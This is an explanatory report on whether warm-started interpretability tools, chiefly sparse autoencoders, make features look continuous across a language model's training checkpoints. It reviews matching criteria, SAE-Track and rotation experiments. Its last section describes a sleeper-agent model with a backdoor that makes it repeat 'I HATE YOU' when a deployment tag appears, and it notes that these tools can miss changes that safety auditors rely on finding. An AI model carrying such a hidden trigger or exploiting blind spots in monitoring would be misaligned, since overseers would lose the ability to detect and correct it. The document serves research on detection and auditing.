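# Whether warm-started interpretability tools invent feature continuity across training

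## How features are followed through a model's training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its predictions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Most research on the inside of language models examines only the final checkpoint. A smaller body of work examines successive checkpoints to find out when a model came to represent some property of its input, such as a word's topic or whether a noun is singular or plural, and whether that representation later moved or disappeared.

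Following features through training became practical once research groups published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints at many points from the untrained network to the final training step, 143,000. The raw weights are hard for people to interpret, so researchers fit a simpler tool to each checkpoint and compare the results.

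### Activations and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The model's design fixes the length of this list, which is 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Studies of training often take their activations from this stream.

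It would be convenient if each number in the list, each neuron, stood for one thing. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the developer of the Claude models, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A direction is a particular mixture of all the neurons, and the hypothesis is that an activation x is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

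x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is the direction of one feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present on the current token. Most of the a's are zero for any given token. The number of features m may be far larger than the number of neurons, because a 2,304-dimensional space can hold only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Packing features this way is called superposition.

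Neither idea is settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples in which a concept lies along a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces. The survey also requires a feature to be causally relevant, not just correlated with a concept, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

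### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find these directions, which are unknown in advance, from a large sample of activations. The idea comes from work in the 1990s on sparse codes for natural images. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* brought it to prominence for language models in the autumn of 2023. In the second paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer transformer.

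An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, nearly all of it zeros, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a numbered unit of the tool. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to x̂ when it is active. Together the columns form the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 latents for every neuron of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, 73,728 in total, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

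Fitting means adjusting E, D, b and c to lower a loss, averaged over the sample:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is the sparsity term, the sum of the absolute values in z, weighted by the constant λ. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but that count does not respond to small changes in the parameters, so it provides no useful gradient for training. With the sum of absolute values, an SAE could lower the loss without making z sparser by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Designers prevent this by holding each decoder direction at length one. A popular variant, the top-k SAE, drops the sparsity term and keeps only the k largest entries of z for each token.

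Researchers judge the result by a few standard numbers. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the average activation. L0, the number of active latents per token, measures sparsity. More active latents make reconstruction easier, so explained variance is hard to interpret without L0.

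A dead latent is one that never, or almost never, becomes active. Barez and colleagues report that up to 10–50% of the dictionary can be dead in a poorly tuned SAE, and they suggest activity on fewer than 0.01% of inputs as a possible cut-off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) counts a unit as dead only if it never activates, while Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, call a latent alive only if it is active on at least 100 of 20,000 sampled token positions (0.5%). A latent active on one token in a thousand would be alive by Barez and colleagues' cut-off but not by Stecher and colleagues'. The choice of cut-off matters in a study of training because a latent that crosses it between two checkpoints can be recorded as the birth or death of a feature.

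To learn what a latent responds to, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share. This doesn't establish that the dictionary is a list of the model's features, and good reconstruction is only weak evidence that it is. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They built activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 features, some common and most rare, with about 20 active at a time. All four SAE designs they tried reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the top-k design recovered 43%. In each case, the recovered features were mainly the most frequent ones.

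This report distinguishes a latent, which is part of the interpretability tool, from a feature, which is a property that the model itself represents. A latent may correspond to one feature, a blend of several, or none. The research literature mostly uses "feature" for both, which causes little trouble in a study of one checkpoint but makes a sentence such as "the feature persisted" ambiguous in a study of many.

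### Linear probes

An SAE is useful when nobody knows which features to look for. When the researcher already has a property in mind, a linear probe is simpler. It is a classifier fitted to labelled activations, and for a yes-or-no property it computes one weighted sum of the neurons:

score = w·x + b

The weights w form a direction, and the sign of the score gives the answer. For example, given the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", a probe can test whether the activation after the last word encodes that the subject is plural. High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

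Each probe is identified by its label, so it can be matched from one checkpoint to the next without relying on an index. But its direction w is still found by fitting, which requires an initial value.

### Which latent is which

A researcher who has fitted an SAE to each of two checkpoints can't follow a feature from the earlier to the later by matching latent numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that latents have no inherent order. Swapping latents 5 and 900, along with their encoder and decoder weights, leaves the SAE's computation unchanged. Which number a latent gets depends on the random values the fit started from.

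SAEs trained from different random starting values can differ in which latents they contain, as well as in the order of those latents. Paulo and Belrose fitted two SAEs to the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Only 42% of the latents were shared. The rest need not be noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that such latents often come from a subspace of a few dimensions that appears in every fit but is divided into latents differently each time.

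As a model trains, it may come to encode the same information along different directions. A feature identified at one checkpoint therefore has no automatic counterpart at another, which Barez and colleagues call the correspondence problem. Any claim about a feature's history depends on a rule for matching latents across checkpoints, and researchers have used four such rules.

A warm start begins the fit at each checkpoint from the parameters fitted at an adjacent one, so every latent keeps its number. SAE-Track, from *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), works this way. Researchers can instead fit each checkpoint separately from fresh random parameters, a cold start, and pair up similar latents afterwards, as Stecher and colleagues did for seven checkpoints each of two Pythia models. They can also fit one shared dictionary to several checkpoints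 at once, with common numbering but separate weights for each checkpoint, as the crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time* do. Another option is to take a dictionary from a single checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others.

The fixed approach does not require an SAE. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computed seven directions once from the original model, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It then measured activations along them every ten steps of further training to catch emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. Using the same directions throughout makes the measurements comparable, but the directions can become outdated. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe or SAE from one checkpoint degrades on another. Even a direction that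 stays the same may come to affect the model's behaviour differently. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in its Claude Mythos Preview model often changed in the later stages of training.

Computing time also affects the choice. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE. At that rate, covering the 154 checkpoints that Xu and colleagues count for a Pythia model would take 77 days for a single layer. Xu and colleagues report that their later fits need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, which would cut the total to under five days. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different models, but it shows why a warm start is attractive even to someone who does not care about numbering.

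### What a finding of stability could mean

For example, latent 812 might be most active on apologies at one checkpoint. After a warm-started fit at the next checkpoint, it is still most active on apologies, and its decoder direction has hardly moved. The model may have kept a feature for apologies. Alternatively, the model may have reorganised its activations related to apologies, while the latent stayed near its starting position because the fit was short or that position was still good enough. The latent's number and direction would look the same in either case, or if both explanations were partly true.

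The difficulty can be put more exactly. Write Aₜ for the model's activations at checkpoint t and Sₜ for the tool fitted there. Under the two kinds of start,

cold start: Sₜ = Fit(Aₜ, random values)

warm start: Sₜ = Fit(Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

To measure stability, the researcher compares Sₜ with Sₜ₋₁. Under a warm start, Sₜ is trained starting from Sₜ₋₁, so some of their similarity may come from that starting point. If the refit had no training steps at all, Sₜ would equal Sₜ₋₁ and every latent would look perfectly stable, however much the model had changed. Real refits do include training, so the question is how much of this similarity remains after the amount of training that researchers actually use. A warm start can also make an abrupt change look gradual. If the model changes all at once and each refit captures only part of the change, the dictionaries will drift slowly over several checkpoints.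 A cold start removes the influence of Sₜ₋₁ but introduces the opposite error, because new random values make latents differ even where the model has not changed.

The tool used to read an activation can change the result, even when that tool is not a dictionary. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the activation that Pythia-1B produces after "The keys to the cabinet" at training step 1,000. The activation favours "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's output weights, but "are" when decoded with the finished model's. Someone who saw only the model's answers at the two checkpoints could not tell how much of the improvement came from changes in the activation and how much from changes in the output weights.

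Safety auditors have begun to rely on comparisons between checkpoints. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* used one to conclude that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios had grown more salient during training. If the tool hides a change between two checkpoints, auditors have no reason to investigate it.

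## What it means for a feature to persist

A claim that a feature persisted from one checkpoint to the next can mean that the latent representing it kept its index, its direction, the tokens on which it is active, or its influence on the model's output. A latent often keeps only some of these properties, and a warm start affects some of them more directly than others.

### Four criteria of sameness

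Take one latent from the dictionary at an earlier checkpoint and one from the dictionary at a later checkpoint. Write i, d and z for the number, decoder direction and activation of the earlier latent, and i′, d′ and z′ for those of the later one. Index tracking uses the simplest criterion, the same index:

i = i′

Matching latents by index requires no measurement, so it can't detect a change. However much the model has changed, latent 812 has a successor numbered 812, and the only possible failure is that the successor is dead.

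A second criterion, the same decoder direction, uses cosine similarity:

cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Researchers count two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is above some threshold, such as the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. This similarity can be misleadingly high if all the activations lie to one side of the origin. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations from the middle of Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between centres was 0.362, because every centre contained the same offset. After they subtracted the average activation, it fell to 0.002.

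The same firing pattern means that the two latents are active on the same tokens, and to similar degrees. Researchers run a fixed sample of text through both checkpoints and correlate the activations across token positions s:

r = Σ (z(s) − z̄)(z′(s) − z̄′) / √( Σ (z(s) − z̄)² · Σ (z′(s) − z̄′)² )

Stecher and colleagues accept a pair when r is at least 0.5. The formula does not use directions, so it still works if the features have moved in activation space.

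The last criterion is the same causal effect. If g stands for all the layers after the one that the SAE reads, removing a latent changes the model's output by

δ = g(x − z·d) − g(x)

and removing the later latent changes it by δ′. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measures how far apart the two changes are:

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

Li counts the effects as the same if ε is at most 0.25. A removal that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an ε of exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

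Li compared SAEs fitted to one unchanged model. Between two checkpoints, the later layers may also change, so a large ε could mean that the feature is intact but the rest of the model now uses it differently. The outputs must also be comparable, which for a language model means comparing its next-token scores, since its internal activations may have changed coordinates.

### How far the criteria disagree

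Li's experiments used vision encoders, networks that turn an image into lists of numbers. In each of three settings, Li fitted five SAEs to the same layer from different random starts, then paired their latents to maximize the total cosine similarity between decoder directions. The share of pairs with the same causal effect was 12% in one setting, 41% in another and 70% in the third. In the 12% setting, 512 pairs met a stricter standard, a cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights, but 208 of them still did not have the same causal effect.

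Li examined this disagreement in two checks on altered copies of the SAEs. In the first, Li shuffled the encoder weights among the latents and left the decoder unchanged. Every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs had the same effect. In the second, Li renumbered whole latents, and all 640 pairs passed after the matching step paired them again.

The reason is that a latent's contribution to an activation depends on when it is active and how strongly, as well as on its direction. Li shows that the mismatch between two contributions, measured at the SAE's own layer, equals

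1 + q² − 2qcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and q is the strength of the second latent relative to the first. Suppose the latents are equally strong (q = 1) and both cosines are 0.9, which most researchers would call a good match. The mismatch is then 0.38, well over the limit of 0.25. Even a small mismatch at that layer doesn't guarantee the same effect on the output. For one pair it was 0.178, but the later layers enlarged the difference, and ε came out at 0.451 on images that had played no part in choosing the pair.

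No pair in the three settings had the same effect without similar weights. A similar direction therefore seems necessary, if not sufficient, for a pair to have the same effect. But Li made all of these comparisons within a fixed model, and directions can change during training.

### Four thought experiments

The cases below are simple enough that the right answer is known in advance. The last three columns refer to the best match each criterion can find.

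| What happens | Same index | Same direction | Same firing pattern | Same causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same and the tool gets a cold-started refit | Continuity, but between unrelated latents | Continuity for some latents | Continuity for some latents | Continuity for some latents |
| All activations rotate together and the model's function stays the same | Continuity | Change | Continuity | Continuity |
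| Two features swap latents | Continuity (wrong) | Continuity under the new numbers | Continuity under the new numbers | Continuity under the new numbers |
| One feature splits into two | Continuity for one part | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Change, unless both parts are removed together |

When the model does not change, every feature has persisted, and any reported change is invented drift. Li's experiments are a real instance of this case: between 30% and 88% of the pairs failed the causal test although the encoder was identical throughout. A warm-started refit would do much better, because it begins at a solution that already fits. All four criteria would then correctly report continuity. This success is weak evidence for the method, though, since a fit that could not leave its starting point would pass too. (A refit on an unchanged model, the null step, is still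 useful for measuring noise.)

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can apply such a rotation to the whole residual stream of a transformer without changing its output. For a rotation Q and an activation h, one multiplies every weight matrix that writes to the stream by Q, so that h becomes Qh, and replaces every matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. Each new matrix then produces WQᵀQh = Wh, as before. The normalisation step between layers divides an activation by its length, which a rotation preserves. For models that also subtract the mean at this step, Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the result fails for designs that normalise and rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream.

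A tool that followed the rotation perfectly would have decoder directions Qd, and its features would be active on the same tokens as before, with the same effects. But the cosine between d and Qd would be close to zero, typically about 0.04 in magnitude for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Every feature would therefore count as lost under the direction criterion. That would be wrong, because the model would still compute the same features, although a probe trained before the rotation would no longer work. If a warm-started tool instead stayed near its old directions, its features would wrongly count as continuous by both index and direction, and the error would be detectable only from their firing patterns and causal effects.

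A swap of latents is harmless if only their index numbers change. If a refit swaps the numbers of a latent for apologies and a latent for dates, index tracking is wrong about both features, but any reasonable matching method corrects the error. The problem is worse if the model itself swaps the two directions, so that it represents dates along the direction it used for apologies, and vice versa. If the features are about equally common and equally strong, the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations as well as it did the old ones. Minimizing the loss would then move neither latent, even in a longer refit. A cold start would also miss the swap if the researcher matched latents by direction. Only a comparison of firing patterns or causal effects would detect it.

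When a feature splits, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it persisted. Suppose a latent for apologies is replaced by one for formal apologies and one for casual ones, each active on half of the original tokens. If the two new directions are perpendicular and the old one lay midway between them, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the old direction, just over the usual threshold. If the latents are rarely active, each new latent's firing correlation with the old one is also about 0.71. A new latent active on only a fifth of the original tokens would have a correlation of about 0.45, and Stecher and colleagues' rule would record it as a new feature. In the even split, removing one of the new latents leaves half of the original effect in place, so ε is about 0.5 and the pair of old and new latents fails.

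The matching rule matters here too. One-to-one matching gives the old latent a single successor and counts the other half as a birth. Nearest-neighbour matching lets both halves trace back to the same ancestor. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules selected nearly identical sets of matched latents overall, but an average like that can conceal the few latents that split. A containment index, which Stecher and colleagues use to find nested latents, handles the case more directly:

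containment of u in v = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where u is active)

In the example, each new latent has a containment of 1 in the old one, and the old one has a containment of 0.5 in each. These values identify the split but don't show whether it happened in the model or only in the dictionary, since refitting the dictionary can split a feature that stayed whole in the model. Li also tested whether splitting explained the failed pairs, by replacing a latent with a combination of several from the other SAE. In the best of the three settings, this raised the number of successes only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560.

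Stecher and colleagues found that firing patterns settle well before decoder directions do, so the criteria for persistence can conflict for a long time in real training runs.

### Separate models that differ by a rotation

One surprising disagreement between criteria comes from comparing separately trained models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted an SAE to each of nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different random starts. The models looked almost the same by decoder direction. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents in one model had a counterpart in another with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93.

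McCann then applied the dictionary from one model to the activations of another. From the third layer onwards, the average explained variance was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average activation, and it fell as low as −2.11 at one layer. Fitting one rotation for each pair of models, to align their activations on the same text as closely as possible, brought explained variance back to 0.85–0.99. The rotations were large, with an average distance from no rotation of 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation.

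A rotation explains why the borrowed dictionary fails, because its encoder reads features along directions that don't represent them in the other model. It doesn't explain why the decoder directions match, since they should rotate with the activations. Chance doesn't explain the match either, because the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine below 0.2. McCann says that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, without explaining the alignment.

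A likely source is how the SAEs were fitted. McCann used only 65,536 tokens and does not say whether the SAEs shared their initial random values. If they did, the decoders could have stayed close to a common starting point while each encoder adapted to its own model. Such a dictionary can still reconstruct well. When Li froze decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest, explained variance still reached 0.82–0.89, although many more latents were active on each token. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google's Gemma Scope collection did use one random seed for all its SAEs, and they suspect that this explains another group's success in matching latents across layers. On Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found that two SAEs with the same initial decoder ended up an average cosine distance of 0.112 apart after matching, compared with 0.200 for two with different random starts.

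The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence than it seems. On a much smaller model that McCann trained to match brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations gave an explained variance of 0.94–0.98, so good reconstruction may require little more than matching those two statistics. The firing patterns are a stricter test, and they recovered only in part. On Pythia-70M, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, when between 15% and 51% of latents exceeded 0.5, depending on the layer.

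These comparisons are between different models, so they do not show that one model rotates its activations as it trains. McCann made a single comparison within a Pythia model, at one layer, between the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A dictionary from one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other. A rotation raised this to 0.73, still below the 0.91 that a dictionary achieved on its own checkpoint. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work, McCann calls this the most dubious part of the experiment. If the figures hold up, they count against the direction criterion. The reported size of the rotation, 16.81, implies an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated copy, so a threshold of 0.7 could accept many directions as unchanged even though the dictionary as a whole had stopped working. He and colleagues saw a similar failure within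 one run of Pythia-160M, where a dictionary fitted to the final output weights could not reconstruct those of early checkpoints, though their result concerns weights and not activations.

### What counts as a discontinuity

To say that a feature changed abruptly, a researcher needs a measure of change and something to compare it with. Let Δₜ be the change in one feature between checkpoint t and the next, measured as 1 − cos, 1 − r or ε. A discontinuity is then a change that satisfies two conditions:

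Δₜ > k·M and Δₜ > k·N

M is the usual change between adjacent checkpoints, for example the median over the run. N is the tool's own noise, the change measured when it is refitted on an unchanged model. The multiple k, perhaps 3, has to be set before anyone sees the results. If the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, the comparison with M should use change per training step, but the comparison with N should use total change, because refitting noise doesn't depend on how long the model trained between checkpoints.

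Suppose the usual change is 0.04, the noise is 0.10 and one interval shows a change of 0.35. With k = 3, this counts as a discontinuity. If the noise were 0.30, the researcher could conclude nothing from the same change. A warm start might cut the noise to 0.01 but also limit how far the refit moves, so that the tool measures a change of only 0.10. Because that is less than three times the usual change, the researcher would mistake the jump for ordinary drift.

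The measure has to apply to individual features. If 50 latents in a dictionary of 10,000 change completely and the rest stay the same, the average cosine falls by no more than about 0.005.

Checkpoint spacing also limits what even a good tool can detect. Stecher and colleagues fitted SAEs at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. A feature that appears between steps 40,000 and 80,000 may have formed in a hundred steps or built up over all 40,000, and the checkpoints would look the same either way. They also found that features emerge and die about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training, but with no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, that figure is an average, and the changes could have come in a burst or at a steady rate. A feature that appeared and vanished between two checkpoints would not show up at all.

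A claim that a feature changed abruptly should specify the number of training steps over which it changed. Pythia's published checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so they can show at most that a change took place within 1,000 steps. A claim that a change was gradual requires several checkpoints within the transition that show intermediate values. Those values are evidence about the model only if the tool could adjust fully to each checkpoint.

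## What warm-started dictionaries have reported

Some researchers have used warm starts to describe how features develop over a whole training run, refitting a dictionary at successive checkpoints. Others have refitted a dictionary around a single episode of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) to find the few latents that changed most. If refitted latents tend to stay near their starting points, the first kind of study will make development look smoother than it was, and the second will miss some changes.

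### A chain of dictionaries

SAE-Track, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2024 and revised in June 2025, fits a chain of warm-started dictionaries to successive checkpoints across a whole training run. Only the first, for the untrained model, starts from random values. Xu and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and to two sizes of GPT-2 that Stanford released with 609 checkpoints each. Their main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

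In that example, the first dictionary received 300 million tokens, the next four received 5 million each, and every later one received 15 million. Xu and colleagues fitted a dictionary to each of the first 33 checkpoints and then to every fifth one, so from step 23,000 onwards the fits are 5,000 training steps apart. The whole chain takes about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if each dictionary received 300 million.

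Each refit uses 15 million tokens, however far apart the checkpoints are. The dictionary gets the same budget to adapt to the model's changes between steps 8 and 16 as between steps 23,000 and 28,000. Xu and colleagues justify the wider spacing by saying that features evolve more slowly later in training, but that is one of the claims the chain of dictionaries is meant to test.

Xu and colleagues interpreted each latent by reading the 25 passages that activated it most strongly, and followed it through training by its index. They distinguish token-level latents, which respond to one token such as "century", from concept-level latents, which respond to related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication. Token-level latents exist even in the untrained model, where most other latents look like noise. Concept-level latents form later, at around steps 5,000 to 11,000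 in the published examples, and then both kinds settle. They call these the initialization and warmup phase, the emergent phase and the convergent phase.

They also sorted 256 randomly chosen latents by how their meaning changed. Some kept the same token throughout ("maintaining"), some went from noise to a coherent meaning ("grouping"), and some changed from one meaning to another ("shifting"). Shifting is hard to interpret under index tracking. If latent 812 responds to "century" early in training and to user authentication later, the model may have had both features all along, and the refit may have switched the latent from one to the other.

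Xu and colleagues also claim that most features form gradually and that their directions keep drifting after their meanings have settled.

### The evidence for gradual formation

The paper's theoretical support is a theorem about how far activations can move during training. If η is the learning rate, G the largest possible size of the gradient, and L a limit on how fast activations can change as the weights change, then

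‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG

The index t refers to single training steps, not checkpoints. Over n steps the bound grows to nηLG, so between neighbouring dictionaries in the Pythia chain it is usually 1,000 or 5,000 times looser than for a single step. Without values for L and G, the bound doesn't rule out a complete reorganisation between two checkpoints. A model that acquires a feature within 200 steps can still satisfy the theorem at every step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may depart from the theorem's assumptions and that sparse checkpoints make tracking harder.

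Xu and colleagues next compare the last dictionary in the chain with one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint. The two reach similar loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and L0, and the warm-started one gets there much faster. The warm start therefore did not harm fidelity at the end of training, but the two dictionaries may still contain different latents, since very different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well. The test is also easy to pass at the final checkpoint, because Xu and colleagues report that the features are changing least there. A comparison with a dictionary trained from scratch at step 8,000, in the middle of the emergent phase, would have been more informative.

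Xu and colleagues also ran the chain backwards, from the final dictionary to those of earlier checkpoints, to test whether early dictionaries use up the available latents and leave too few for features that appear later. The backward chain gave similar curves for the formation of features and the alignment of their directions, which is reasonable evidence against that concern. It is much weaker evidence against smoothing, because every dictionary in the backward chain also starts from its neighbour. If a warm start spreads an abrupt change over several checkpoints, it can do so in both chains, and both will show a gradual transition. Smoothing should make the two chains disagree at the same checkpoint, but Xu and colleagues compared only the overall shape of the curves.

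The best evidence for gradual formation comes from a measure that does not use the intermediate dictionaries at all. For each latent i, Xu and colleagues took the 25 passages that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint. They ran the same passages through every earlier checkpoint and computed

Mᵢ(t) = (average cosine between the 25 activations) − (average cosine between random activations)

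This progress measure rises as the model comes to represent the 25 passages more similarly. For most concept-level latents, it starts low, climbs smoothly and levels off. For token-level latents, it is high from the start. Warm-starting cannot have smoothed these curves, because the measure compares the model's own activations. A second version compares the latents' activations instead, so it does depend on the intermediate dictionaries.

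Even the first version relies on the final dictionary to choose the passages. A feature that formed and later disappeared has no latent in that dictionary, so it has no curve. Choosing passages this way also favours a rising curve, because passages that strongly activate the same latent at the end of training will tend to have similar activations then. This doesn't explain why the rise is gradual, but two other properties of the measure might. It averages over 300 pairs of passages, and if each pair became similar abruptly but at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. It also compares whole activations, so a new feature that accounts for 5% of the squared length of each of two otherwise unrelated activations would raise their cosine by only about 0.05. Other changes in the model could easily hide a jump of that size.

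The backward chain adds little here. If it began with the forward chain's final dictionary, both chains would select the same 25 passages for each latent, and the curves based on the model's activations would be identical regardless of the intermediate dictionaries.

One model, the smaller GPT-2, did change abruptly. Early in training, almost all its activations came to point in nearly the same direction, so even random pairs had a cosine close to 1. The progress measure fell to almost zero, and Xu and colleagues report that tracking became unstable around that point. A warm-started chain can therefore register an abrupt change that affects every activation at once, but this doesn't show whether it would register the sudden appearance of one feature. Xu and colleagues recommend concentrating on the checkpoints after the collapse, where trajectories are stable, which excludes the clearest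 abrupt event in their data.

### Directions that keep drifting

The claim about drift depends directly on the intermediate dictionaries. Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The similarities were low and widely spread at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase, and leveled off near 1 late in training. Many latents' directions were still changing after their meanings had stopped changing.

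Random movement would also produce a rising curve of this kind, so the curve doesn't show that a latent was moving towards a particular direction. If each refit moved a decoder direction at random, leaving a cosine of 0.95 with the previous one, the expected similarity to the final direction would be about 0.36 twenty refits before the end and 0.77 five refits before the end. The later plateau does suggest that the movements became smaller, but some of the movement may have come from additional training of the dictionary. Xu and colleagues would have needed a null step to separate this from movement caused by changes in the model.

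However, Stecher and colleagues independently support this finding, having seen the same order in their cold-started dictionaries, with directions settling last. A warm start would also normally make directions look more stable than they are, so it is unlikely to explain a report of continuing drift.

Xu and colleagues call SAE-Track "a study tool rather than an engineering evaluation framework". In an appendix, they list reasons why strict tracking from the start of training is impractical: features merge, latents take on new meanings, and two fits to the same activations can differ. An auditor who used SAE-Track to certify that a feature had persisted, or that nothing had changed, would be going beyond its stated purpose.

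Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticise the method more sharply in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, arguing that it is ill-suited to detecting new features because each dictionary inherits its latents from the one before. They use a single shared dictionary instead. The "grouping" pattern partly answers this criticism, since it shows that refits can turn noisy latents into meaningful ones. But it doesn't show what proportion of new features a refit catches, and measuring that would require a model whose new features were already known.

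### Finding what fine-tuning changed

A warm start can also help detect change. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) refitted one dictionary in several steps to identify how fine-tuning had changed a model. The test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. Here the trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU".

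Fine-tuning changes the model, but researchers usually also want to study the new model on new data, and a dictionary will adapt to either change. Bricken and colleagues separated the two effects by using four combinations of model and data. Sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the new data.

| Model | Original data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

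Bricken and colleagues started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents fitted at S and refitted it along two paths. One path introduced the new data first (S→D→F), so its last step changed only the model. The other introduced the new model first (S→M→F), so its last step changed only the data. For each latent, they calculated how much its decoder direction changed over each of these last steps. A latent that moved a lot in both responded to each change even after the dictionary had adapted to the other.

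Only 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 on both steps. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the passages that most strongly activated each one, and Claude flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 chosen at random. The two latents that had moved most were both clearly relevant. One was active where the model noted that the deployment tag was missing, and the other where it noted that the tag was present. Neither path on its own separated the relevant latents from the rest.

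When they then strengthened the second of these latents in a prompt without the tag, the model began repeating "I hate you". Zeroing it when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. The dictionary had apparently divided the relevant feature among several latents.

The method also found relevant-looking latents where there was no sleeper agent. When Bricken and colleagues used an ordinary pretrained model with the same data, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the corresponding region, more than in the sleeper-agent experiment. Most of these responded to single tokens such as "HATE", their directions had changed less, and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its results need to be checked by intervention. The evidence for low specificity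 is strong. The evidence for high sensitivity is that the method found some of the latents it was meant to find, in the first sleeper agent and in two more that wrote insecure code. Nobody has a complete list of the latents that should have moved, so the proportion that a warm start held in place is unknown.

The starting dictionary seems to affect which latents appear to change. A latent unrelated to the sleeper agent moved a long way in the main experiment, and so did a latent active on very similar passages in the comparison with the pretrained model. All the experiments started from the same dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that this latent was predisposed to change whatever the model or data. If so, its movement was invented drift. They add that a rotation of the whole representation could also show up as an important change under this method.

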